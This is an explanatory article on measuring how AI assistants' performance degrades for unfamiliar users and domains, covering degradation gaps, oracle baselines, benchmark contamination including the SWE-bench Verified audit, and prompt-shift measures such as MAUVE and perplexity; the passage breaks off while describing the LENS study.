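# Evaluating how AI assistants degrade on unfamiliar users and unseen domains

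## What it means for an assistant to degrade

An AI assistant is a language model, with or without tools such as web search, that answers requests or carries out tasks for a person in conversation. Developers test assistants before release, mostly on the kinds of requests they had in mind while building them. People then ask for different things and word their requests differently, and the success rate often falls. Measuring that fall is one part of the study of robustness. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines the field broadly, so that it also includes paraphrases, typing errors and deliberate attacks. Degradation on unfamiliar users and unseen domains is a narrower topic, limited to ordinary people and ordinary requests that differ from those in the tests.

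*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of May 2024, on the retail half of τ-Bench, a public test in which an assistant changes orders and handles returns in a mock database. The customer in τ-Bench is normally a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer's part. When GPT-4o also played the customer, the assistant completed 67.8% of 115 tasks. Real people then played the customer in 18 of those tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, on which the assistant averaged 50% with simulated customers. With Americans who described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English, the assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average. With Americans who described themselves as Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the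 time, although the model and the pool of tasks were the same.

A developer who had looked only at the simulated customers would have missed those 11 points. The problem persists with newer models. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), an assistant running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones, who tend to volunteer every detail at the start and never lose patience.

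### Error, and the difference between two errors

To measure degradation, an evaluator must first define the requests the assistant gets. Statisticians do this with a distribution, which describes every request that could arrive and how often it arrives. Here P is the distribution behind the developer's tests, and Q is the distribution among the new customers. A loss function scores the assistant's response to each request against what counts as a good response. The simplest loss is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a completed one. The expected error under P, or err(P), is the average loss over requests that come from P, with common requests counting for more than rare ones. With the simplest loss, err(P) is the failure rate.

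The degradation gap is then a subtraction:

degradation gap = err(Q) − err(P)

When performance is measured by success rate, degradation is the rate in the reference condition minus the rate in the new one. A condition can be any kind of user, subject, place or period whose results the evaluator keeps separate. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a non-language example in which a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict employment was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland, a gap of 9 percentage points. For the two groups of shoppers, the gap is 11.2 points.

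### The choice of reference

Choosing a baseline for measuring degradation is harder than calculating the drop from it, and much of the disagreement about how badly models degrade comes from that choice.

Degradation is usually measured against a model's score on its old test set. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on new examples from A, but 75 on domain B and 75 on domain C. It seems to have lost 15 points on each. But if a model trained on B would score 80 on B, and a model trained on C would score only 70 on C, then the first model is 5 points behind the specialist on B and 5 points ahead of the specialist on C. Its result on C is hard to call a failure to generalise.

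A specialist of this kind is an oracle model: a comparison model that has trained on data from the new condition, and so shows what was attainable there. Calderon and colleagues call the fall from the old test score the source drop, and the shortfall against the oracle the target drop. The two differ by a fixed amount:

source drop = target drop + (score at home in the old domain − oracle's score in the new domain)

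For B this gives 15 = 5 + 10, and for C it gives 15 = −5 + 20. The bracketed term reflects how hard the two domains are and doesn't depend on whether a model moves between them. A difference in difficulty can also hide a shortfall. A model from C that scores 85 on A has gained 15 points on its home score of 70 but is still 5 points below a model from A, and an evaluator watching only its score would see no problem.

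For the same reason, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten real-world shifts, recommends holding the test data fixed and varying the training data. It acknowledges, however, that there is seldom enough labelled data from the new condition to do this properly.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used real conversations from a collection called WildChat. They grouped users by when they first appeared and how much they wrote, then trained two copies each of three small open models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). One copy, the oracle, trained on prompts from the same group as the test prompts, and the other, the outsider, trained on prompts from a different group. GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and picked the better of the two responses.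 The outsider lost about 87% of these contests and won about 2%. When the groups differed only by months, it lost 44% and won 37%.

These figures are shares of contests lost, and an answer can lose every contest by a small margin, so the paper's headline average loss of 73% across all its settings does not mean that quality fell by 73%. The comparison may also have favoured the oracle, which was trained on prompts from the users it was tested on. Heavy users in WildChat often send the same template repeatedly, so the training data may have included near copies of the test prompts, even though no prompt appeared in both sets.

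An assistant's performance can also be compared with that of people, or with its performance when a different user asks the same question. The τ-Bench comparison is of the second kind. It keeps the tasks the same but cannot control what the customer says. A shopper who forgets to mention one of the items in the instructions will fail the task however good the assistant is. Seshadri and colleagues found that the difference between dialects remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < 0.001), but the score still measures the user and the assistant together.

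The right reference depends on the purpose. A company deciding whether its assistant is fit to serve a new group wants to know how that group fares compared with existing customers. A developer deciding whether to collect more training data needs the oracle, because the old test score doesn't show whether the data would help.

### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q. The probability of a request x with correct answer y is the probability of the request times the probability of that answer given the request, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x). Either factor can differ between P and Q.

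Often only the inputs change. This is called covariate shift. Our shop tested its assistant on short typed questions in standard English, but now it gets rambling voice transcripts, or English mixed with Hindi, while its refund rule stays the same.

Sometimes the right answer to the same input changes, which researchers call label shift or concept shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. In the shop, the correct answer to "can I still return this after three weeks?" is yes until the shop cuts its return period to two weeks. Better language skills don't help here, because the assistant has to be told about the change. The same review points out that adding a marker for the domain to the input turns this problem into the milder one of changed inputs. A shop can do this by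 putting the current policy in the instructions that accompany each conversation.

Finally, the proportions of known groups can change. Koh and colleagues model the population as a mixture of groups, each with its own distribution and weight, and let only the weights change. For example, an assistant might serve the same kinds of customers as before, but more of one kind.

This shift is the one most likely to mislead people who track averages. An invented shop has 900 familiar users, for whom the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and 100 unfamiliar users, for whom it succeeds 60% of the time. The average is 87% (810 + 60 = 870 successes in 1,000). If the mix becomes half and half, the average drops to 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. In general, the average falls by the increase in the unfamiliar group's share times the gap between the groups, here 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. The average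 can also rise while the assistant gets worse for unfamiliar users. If an update raises the success rate to 94% for familiar users and lowers it to 50% for unfamiliar ones, the average for the original mix rises to 89.6%, and the developer could report an improvement.

When the assistant can't tell from the text which group a user belongs to, the best interpretation also depends on how many users come from each group. If most people who write "it doesn't run" have bought software, the best guess is that they are complaining. Once mascara buyers outnumber them, the best guess is praise, even though neither group has changed what it means by the phrase.

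Real shifts combine all of this, so it helps to be able to split a gap into parts. Write err(A, B) for the average error when the requests come from A and the right answers are those that hold in B. Cai and colleagues bring in a third set of requests, the shared ones, which are reasonably common in both the old and the new data. They then break the gap as follows:

err(new, new) − err(old, old) =
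[err(shared, old) − err(old, old)]
+ [err(shared, new) − err(shared, old)]
+ [err(new, new) − err(shared, new)]

The middle terms cancel, so the three parts always add up to the total gap. Suppose the error is 10% on old requests, 16% on shared requests under the old answers, 19% on shared requests under the new answers, and 30% on new requests. Of the 20-point gap, 6 points come from a larger share of requests that were familiar but always hard, 3 from changed answers, and 11 from requests that were rare or absent before. Reweighting the old data addresses the first part, collecting new labels addresses the second, and gathering examples from people the old data missed addresses the third.

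To find the shared requests, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell old data from new and give the most weight to the cases it can't assign to either. They tested the method on census tables and satellite images. For free text, the result will depend on how requests are turned into numbers, and a poor choice could misattribute much of the gap. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler split, into changed inputs and changed outcomes, then searches for subgroups in which either one seriously harms performance. The user has to decide in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter.

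### Unfamiliar or merely difficult

An assistant may do worse on tax than on cookery because its training contained little about tax or because tax is harder, and we can't tell which from the raw gap alone.

Calderon and colleagues measured how often difficulty explains a drop in performance, using more than 14,000 domain shifts and 21 models up to GPT-4. For language models given a few examples in the prompt, differences in difficulty between domains accounted for 71% to 99% of the variation in the source drop, depending on the task. When GPT-4 judged the sentiment of reviews, its worst source drop was 11 points, but its worst target drop was 2. These results are strong evidence that not every low score in a new domain is a failure to generalise.

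I would not take it as a clean bill of health, though, and the reason lies in the oracle.

The comparison model was GPT-4 with four worked examples from the new domain in its prompt instead of four from another domain. Four examples will not teach GPT-4 a subject it knows little about, so its ignorance will show up in the figures as difficulty. The study compared its fine-tuned models, which had trained further on a whole set of examples from one domain, with specialists in the new domain. For these models, difficulty explained at least 75% of the variation on five of the seven tasks, but only 27% and 34% on the other two.

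A human baseline is another way to check whether a new domain is harder for everyone. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote new test questions for systems built to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. On passages from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, the systems lost on average 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points of F1, a score out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer. People lost little or nothing. The systems are long obsolete, but the design still works, because if people do as well on Amazon reviews as on Wikipedia, the reviews are not harder for everyone. They might still be harder for any machine, so a human baseline doesn't replace an oracle.

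The remaining control is to match the items by giving the same task in a familiar and an unfamiliar form. *Reasoning or Reciting? (2023)* did this with GPT-4 and other models, for instance by asking them to draw an object upside down, and found that they did worse on the unfamiliar version even when they could do it. The paper acknowledges that people might also do worse under time pressure, but not necessarily if they had time to think and revise.

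Matching familiar and unfamiliar tasks for difficulty is hard, as a dispute over letter puzzles shows. Critics had found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on analogies in a shuffled alphabet where the solver must move two letters along instead of one, and concluded that the models could solve only problems resembling their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replied that people also found the two-letter step harder, and traced GPT-4's trouble to counting. The altered puzzle was therefore harder as well as less familiar, and GPT-4's errors on it reflected a real weakness in counting rather than the general failure on unfamiliar problems that the critics had inferred.

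### New to which stage of training

Unfamiliarity is also relative to a stage of training, because a condition can be new to one stage but not to another. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In instruction tuning, it trains on example requests paired with good responses. In preference training, the developer pushes it towards responses that people, or a model standing in for them, rate highly.

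In the WildChat experiment, Seegmiller and Preum kept the pretrained model fixed and changed only the instruction-tuning prompts, so their gap reflects what was new to that stage. Pretraining did not close the gap in these tests. One of the Paris prompts they print is in French, despite a filter for English. French is hardly new to a model pretrained on web text, but it may well be new to a copy whose instruction tuning used prompts from Massachusetts.

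*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* sorts experiments by whether the shift falls between pretraining and later training, between later training and the test, or between pretraining and a test with no training in between. It has no category for preference training, which matters for assistants. A medical assistant might have read thousands of forum posts in a regional dialect during pretraining, while its preference data came entirely from people writing standard English. It could understand a patient's message but still misjudge when to ask a follow-up question, and more pretraining text in the dialect would be the wrong fix. Outsiders cannot inspect the data from any stage of training for most commercial assistants, so they need separate evidence to claim that a user or subject is new to the model.

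## What makes a user or a domain new to a model

Until a few years ago, the person who designed a language test usually chose the training data too, splitting one dataset into a part for training and a part for testing. Developers now assemble their own training data, much of it from the web, and often don't disclose it, while other people write the tests and put them online. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how test material can reach a model. A web crawl may pick up the published test. The test may be based on text that was already public, such as Wikipedia. The developer of a commercial model may also store the questions an evaluator sends it and train a later model on them.

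Train-test overlap, or contamination, is the presence of test data in the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the main models of 30 developers, with results from before September 2024, had either open training data or a published overlap figure with a clear method. Four models had open training data, and five had a published overlap analysis that qualified. The other 21, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, met neither condition.

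Without the training data, outsiders can only probe the model, for instance by giving it the start of a test item and seeing whether it completes the rest. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tried two such methods on the OPT and OLMo2 models, and most of the results were inconclusive. A developer can also train a model not to reveal what it was trained on.

A further difficulty is that "unseen" can mean two things. An item is unseen if the model never trained on it, though it may still be of a familiar kind. A condition is out-of-distribution if its items are of a different kind from the training data. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) tested ChatGPT on product reviews and medical diagnoses collected after 2021, but acknowledged that they might not be out-of-distribution because both subjects are common on the web. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their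 Training Data* (2026) measured this difference for chemical data. Examples held out from the training period had almost the same mix of elements as the training set, while the mix in the later test set was nearly 13 times further from it.

### How a user can be unfamiliar

A user can be unfamiliar to an assistant because of the form of their language, the tasks they bring, what they leave unsaid, or how little the assistant knows about them. An assistant may handle one of these well and fail on another.

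A shopper who writes in a dialect, mixes English with Hindi or dictates to a phone may want the same things as other shoppers. Kumar and Mishra list unfamiliar style and unfamiliar language as separate difficulties, and cover typing errors and faulty voice transcripts under another heading. An evaluator can test all of these by changing only the wording of a request, since the right answer stays the same.

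Other people write standard English but ask for things that few earlier users wanted. A beekeeper may ask an AI office assistant to plan a season's hive inspections. To test how well the assistant serves her, the evaluator has to collect requests from beekeepers, because rewording old test questions isn't enough, and find someone who can judge the answers. The evaluator also needs an oracle model or a human baseline to check whether the beekeeping requests are simply harder than the old questions.

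People also leave things out, because they forget or because everyone they know would understand. A tenant who wants help with "the deposit letter" may be assuming a local rule that the assistant hasn't been told about. A fixed prompt tests this poorly, because a good assistant would ask a question and the outcome depends on the reply. The evaluator needs a conversation with a real person or with a simulator that withholds information, which simulated shoppers tend not to do.

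Besides the user's message, many assistants receive operator instructions that may describe the customer, and a memory feature may add notes from earlier conversations. The assistant then has less information about a first-time user than about a regular one, even if both type the same sentence. Somebody who borrows a relative's account may be worse off than either, because the notes describe the wrong person. An evaluator can test this by keeping the user and the request the same and comparing responses with no notes, correct notes, and another person's notes.

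Real groups of users usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, a gap between two of the WildChat groups that Seegmiller and Preum compared could come from wording, tasks or both. Evaluators also can't use the same list of groups in every country. Kumar and Mishra report that race and political identity had a significant effect on models' prediction accuracy in the United States, while gender, education and religion played a larger part in Chile.

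### Recent items and private items

The easiest way to check whether a test is new to a model is by date. If the training data stops in June, it can't include a question written in July. OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and claimed that there was no contamination. As Zhang and colleagues recount, a later check showed that GPT-4 solved all of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a drop from all to none.

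A date only establishes that the item is new to that model, and the developer's next model may train on it. Some tests regularly add new questions, which costs money and makes scores hard to compare across years. A recent item can also repeat old material, as a new question about an old Wikipedia article does. A later date may also be only a small shift. In the WildChat experiment, a gap of some months reduced the outsider model's performance far less than a change of user group did.

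An evaluator can instead keep the items off the internet. Outsiders must then trust whoever holds the test, unless a third party can inspect it, and the secrecy weakens as soon as the evaluator sends the items to a developer's server. An unpublished document may also contain sentences that appear elsewhere. To check for this, *Critical Confabulation* (2025) searched the entire public training set of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for every sentence of its unpublished texts. It counted a document as seen if the search returned 100 or more matches. Evaluators of closed models can't run this search because they don't have access to the training data.

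### Users and domains withheld from training

Researchers who train a model themselves can deliberately leave a condition out of its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) did this with images. CLIP, an image model, had learned from a web collection that mixed photographs with drawings and sketches, so its success with sketches did not prove it could handle a new style. When the researchers trained on a version of the collection with only natural images, the model struggled with unfamiliar styles, as earlier models had.

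Splitting the data by user gives the best available evidence that a user is new to the model at the stage of training the researcher controls, but not at earlier stages. The split can also leak. Seegmiller and Preum treated each internet address as one user, so someone who connects from home and from work counts as two and can end up on both sides.

### Searching the training data

With an open corpus, an evaluator can look for the test directly. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search engine for 46 terabytes of web text. They cut each test entry into overlapping fragments of 50 characters, starting a new fragment at each word, and calculated

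η = fragments that appear in the corpus at least once / all fragments

An entry is clean if η, the share of its fragments that the search finds, is below 20%, dirty if η is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. For example, if the search finds 34 of an entry's 40 fragments, η is 85% and the entry is dirty. Of 24 widely used benchmarks, 12 had appreciable contamination, with up to 40% for SQuAD, a reading test.

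A match doesn't always show that the test question itself was online or in the training corpus, though. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match shows that the passage was online, but not that the question or answer was. Stock phrases also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that a law-school admission test matched a training corpus on the words "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". That suggests that the corpus contains questions of the same type, but not that it contains this question.

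Exact search can't find test items that have been reworded in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, however different the wording. They searched all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining text, and had a language model judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of a set of Codeforces problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

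They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on held-out items still rose by 10 to 11 points. So a question can be absent from the training data, even in reworded form, and still be easy for a model that was trained on similar questions from the same benchmark.

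The search found nothing like MuSR in the Olmo 3 data, so the experiment doesn't show that published MuSR scores are inflated. It also doesn't settle whether the training improved reasoning more generally, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on the related comparison test, where a modest improvement might not have shown up.

For a closed model, an evaluator can search the live web and assume that the model may have been trained on what is there. *BenchMarker* (2026) takes this approach to multiple-choice questions, and its web search was better than exact matching in open corpora at detecting whether a question existed online. A hit shows only that the developer could have trained on the question.

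### Counting how often a subject appears

Searching for copies shows whether a model's training data contained a particular item. For a whole subject, it is more useful to know how much relevant text the data contained. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises names of people, places and things to tag 2.1 terabytes of pretraining text. They then counted the documents relevant to each trivia question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and over 55% when there were ten thousand.

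Rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so the researchers tested whether the number of relevant documents in the training data affects accuracy. They chose questions with varying numbers of relevant documents and deleted all of those documents from a web corpus, which removed about 30% of it. They then trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full corpus and another on what remained. Deleting the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had had many of them and barely changed it on questions that had had few. The researchers' comparison with people is less convincing. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they could read the relevant text, while the models had to answer from memory.

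The counts from five corpora put the questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. This helps evaluators who can't see a model's data, because a subject that is rare in an open corpus is probably rare in a closed one. The counts are rough, since only about 60% of the matched documents checked by hand contained relevant information. They also measure subjects rather than users, and a user's dialect could be common in song lyrics but almost absent from requests for tax advice.

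Kandpal and colleagues studied models that are now old, and found that larger models know more and that models able to look things up depend less on how often a fact appeared in training. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists rare, specialised and cultural knowledge among the failures that persist even though scale has improved average performance.

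### Making something new

Experimenters can also create the unfamiliar input themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a toy model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typing errors, and then added errors to a chosen share of the words. The model processed text one character at a time, so the errors could not change how it split words into tokens. With this method, the experimenter knows exactly what is new to the model and can increase it gradually. But a model trained only on clean stories is a poor guide to how an assistant trained on many misspelled forum posts will behave.

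For a web-trained assistant, the equivalent is an invented service, set of rules or language. *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy* (2025) argues that even synthetic tests will be contaminated once developers have used nearly all public text. An invented shop, for example, will probably work much like real ones. If it works very differently, it may be harder as well as less familiar, which was the problem with the shuffled-alphabet puzzles.

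### How SWE-bench Verified stopped being unseen

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. All the material is public, including the original fixes. A task is new to a model that finished training before the fix was published, but a later model may have been trained on it.

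Developers across the industry used the test to show progress in programming until 23 February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores and advised others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

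Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks they examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for features that weren't in it either. A good programmer with no inside knowledge would therefore have struggled to score much above 84%.

These faults also help expose contamination, because a model that passes an unfair test may have been trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, edit_only, that was not explicitly requested in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software.

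OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task text, and Gemini did so from a task's ID number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so a second model checked the clearest cases for such leaks. The audit is good evidence that the test was no longer new to these models, but it doesn't show how many points of any score came from memory, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall.

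Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it posts its own results on the test. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. The best score on the successor's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that test as well. Better models, leaks or both could produce such a rise, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

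### Stating what is new, and to which stage

Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion by writing down what they are claiming. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review led by Dieuwke Hupkes, offers a form for this. It records why the researchers ran an experiment, what kind of generalisation they had in mind, which shift they tested, where the shift came from, and which training stages it lies between.

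Besides changed inputs and changed answers, the review lists full shifts, where both change, and assumed shifts, where researchers claim without checking that the test data differs from the training data. The source of a shift determines how much the experimenter controls. Two collections of text may differ naturally, like reviews from two websites, or a researcher may split one collection by an artificial criterion, such as sentence length. A researcher can also write one of the two collections for the comparison, or generate both. Natural differences are realistic, but several occur at once. Generated differences can be controlled precisely, though results on them may not predict results on real text. According to the review, very few known studies had compared the two.

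For the WildChat comparison between cities, the form would record changed inputs, a natural source, and a shift between instruction tuning and the test. For a result on a commercial assistant, it would often have to record an assumed shift between pretraining and the test.

The review applied its scheme to 619 experiments in 449 papers. Almost half used natural shifts, and only 3% had fairness as their main motive, although the search terms may have missed some fairness experiments. The share of assumed shifts had grown over the previous five years, mostly where researchers tested a pretrained model directly. The review calls this a move in the wrong direction and attributes it to large training corpora that outsiders can't examine.

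### Whether the question still makes sense for web-scale models

One view is that out-of-distribution (OOD) testing now means little, because a model trained on much of the public web has probably already seen whatever an evaluator can easily find. A good score on a "new" domain may then reflect only the breadth of the model's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* argues that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". *User Behavior Prediction* expects the problem to get worse, citing projections that developers will have used all public human text between 2026 and 2032, or even earlier.

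Other papers define what is new relative to a stage of training. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that a drop in score after fine-tuning may reflect how far the test is from all the data the model has seen, including in pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends starting from pretrained models that contain less information about the test, so that the result better reflects the effect of fine-tuning.

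Comparing results with a stated earlier test requires even less knowledge of the training data. The 11-point difference between the two groups of shoppers holds however much African American Vernacular English was in GPT-4o's pretraining data. Knowing the training data would help explain the difference but isn't needed to measure it. Broad pretraining also leaves much uncovered. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goals, the way of interacting or the unstated assumptions change.

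Sceptics are right that a good score alone doesn't show that a closed model can generalise to an unfamiliar user or domain, because its training data may have included similar examples. A bad score can still show that the model generalises poorly, since any such overlap should have helped it.

The size of a gap is less secure, since contamination can affect both sides:

measured gap = true gap + inflation of the reference score − inflation of the new score

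Suppose an assistant would score 80 on an old test and 70 on a test with new users if it had seen neither in training. If leaks into the training data add 8 points to the first score and 2 to the second, the scores become 88 and 72, and the gap grows from 10 points to 16. Old public tests have had the most time to leak, so leaks will often exaggerate degradation. GPT-4's drop from solving all the old Codeforces problems it was tested on to solving none of the new ones is probably due more to an inflated old score than to anything unusual in the new problems.

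## Measuring how far new prompts lie from training prompts

A shop that fine-tuned a model on last year's customer messages can compare those messages with this month's before anyone grades the model's answers. Four common measures quantify the difference between two sets of prompts. None needs correct answers or an oracle, so a developer could run them every night on a deployed assistant. They are useful as a warning only if answers tend to get worse as the distance grows, and the evidence on that is mixed.

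### MAUVE: how far two sets of prompts overlap

MAUVE was introduced in 2021 to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human writing, but it can compare any two collections of text. A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. An algorithm then groups the embeddings of training and new prompts into clusters, ignoring which set they came from. The fraction of training prompts that falls in each cluster gives a histogram p, and the fraction of new prompts gives a histogram q.

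MAUVE compares histograms with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all clusters c:

KL(p‖r) = Σ p(c) · log[p(c) / r(c)]

This is zero if p and r are identical and infinite if p includes a cluster that r lacks. Instead of comparing p with q directly, MAUVE compares each of them with a blend of the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from all new to all old, and the following points trace a curve:

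x = exp(−s · KL(q‖r)), y = exp(−s · KL(p‖r))

The MAUVE score is the area under this curve, which is 1 if the histograms are identical and shrinks as they overlap less. The evaluator chooses the scaling constant s, and a larger s gives a lower score for any histograms that differ.

Suppose half of the shop's old prompts ask about returns and half about parcels, while half of the new ones ask about parcels and half ask for gift advice. With one cluster per topic, p = (½, ½, 0) and q = (0, ½, ½), and the points on the curve are x = (1 − λ)^(s/2) and y = λ^(s/2). With the same prompts, the score is 0.79 if s is 1, 0.50 if s is 2 (where the curve is a straight line), and 0.09 if s is 5.

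The documentation for the *MAUVE* software recommends using the score for relative comparisons with identical settings rather than interpreting its absolute value. It also recommends at least a few thousand texts in each set, because small samples give scores that are too high and less stable. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) mathematically analyses the trade-off in choosing the number of clusters. Too few clusters group different prompts together, while too many leave too few prompts in each to estimate the shares well.

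MAUVE ignores any difference between prompts in the same cluster. In *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) altered texts to see which changes affected their cluster assignments. Shuffling the sentences had a noticeable effect, but deleting every "a" and "the" had little. MAUVE could therefore detect a new subject but miss people who write about a familiar subject in unfamiliar grammar, such as second-language speakers who leave out articles.

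### The Δ-score: how typical the new prompts are

The Δ-score also uses embeddings, but it doesn't sort them into clusters. It comes from Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, where they called it Q. They first define the depth of a prompt x, which is high if x is typical of the old prompts P:

depth(x, P) = 2 − average cosine distance from x to the prompts in P

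The cosine distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. The Δ-score is then the probability that a random new prompt Y is at least as typical of the old set as a random old prompt X:

Δ(P, Q) = Pr[depth(X, P) ≤ depth(Y, P)]

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the new prompt should win half the time, so Δ is 0.5. In the shop, the new questions about parcels are as typical as the old prompts, so they win half of their comparisons. If the requests for gift advice all lie further out than every old prompt, they win none, so Δ = ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = 0.25.

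The score needs fewer texts than MAUVE. In a test on human-written and synthetic sentences, Seegmiller and Preum drew 500 texts from each set 20 times, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.009 around a true value of 0.412.

The Δ-score measures how central the new prompts are, but not how varied they are. If every new customer sent the shop's most typical old question, Δ would rise towards 1 even though most of the old requests had disappeared. A mixture of very typical and very unusual prompts could also average 0.5, the same score as no shift.

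### Perplexity: how surprising the new prompts are

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The evaluator takes a model trained on the old prompts, has it process the new ones, and records the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens y₁ to yₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which a model reaches when it gives every token a probability of 1.

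Perplexity rises with unusual wording, so it should detect a dialect that is rare in the model's training data. It is less sensitive to a new request in ordinary words. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) used 14 pairs of English datasets to compare detectors based on text probabilities with detectors based on a classifier's confidence in its answer. The probability detectors did better on changes of background, such as genre or style, but worse on changes of meaning. Perplexity can also be low for a prompt unlike anything in the model's instruction tuning, because the model may have learned to predict such text from web pages during pretraining.

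### BLEU: how many word sequences recur

The simplest measure counts shared n-grams, which are sequences of n words. BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, calculates the share of one text's n-grams that appear in another for lengths of one to four words and combines the four shares:

BLEU = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of matching single words, p₂ the share of matching pairs, and so on, while b is a penalty for texts that are too short.

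If the old prompt is "can I return this lamp" and the new one is "can I return this call", four of the five words match, along with three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/5, and BLEU is its fourth root, 0.67, although the new request is about a phone call instead of a product return. "How do you get a refund" has no words in common with the old prompt and scores 0, although it may well be the same request. BLEU is good at detecting repeated templates and new vocabulary, but it can't recognise a paraphrase.

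### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum applied all four measures in the WildChat experiment, which they call LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt distribution Shift). WildChat gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a public website in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. LENS used the first message and first answer from 479,000 English conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024.

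Seegmiller and Preum split the prompts separately by time, user and place. They cut the logs into 12 blocks of equal size, which they call months. They grouped users by arrival (early, middle or late) and amount of use (low, medium or high), and eight of the nine possible groups had enough data. They also chose nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo.

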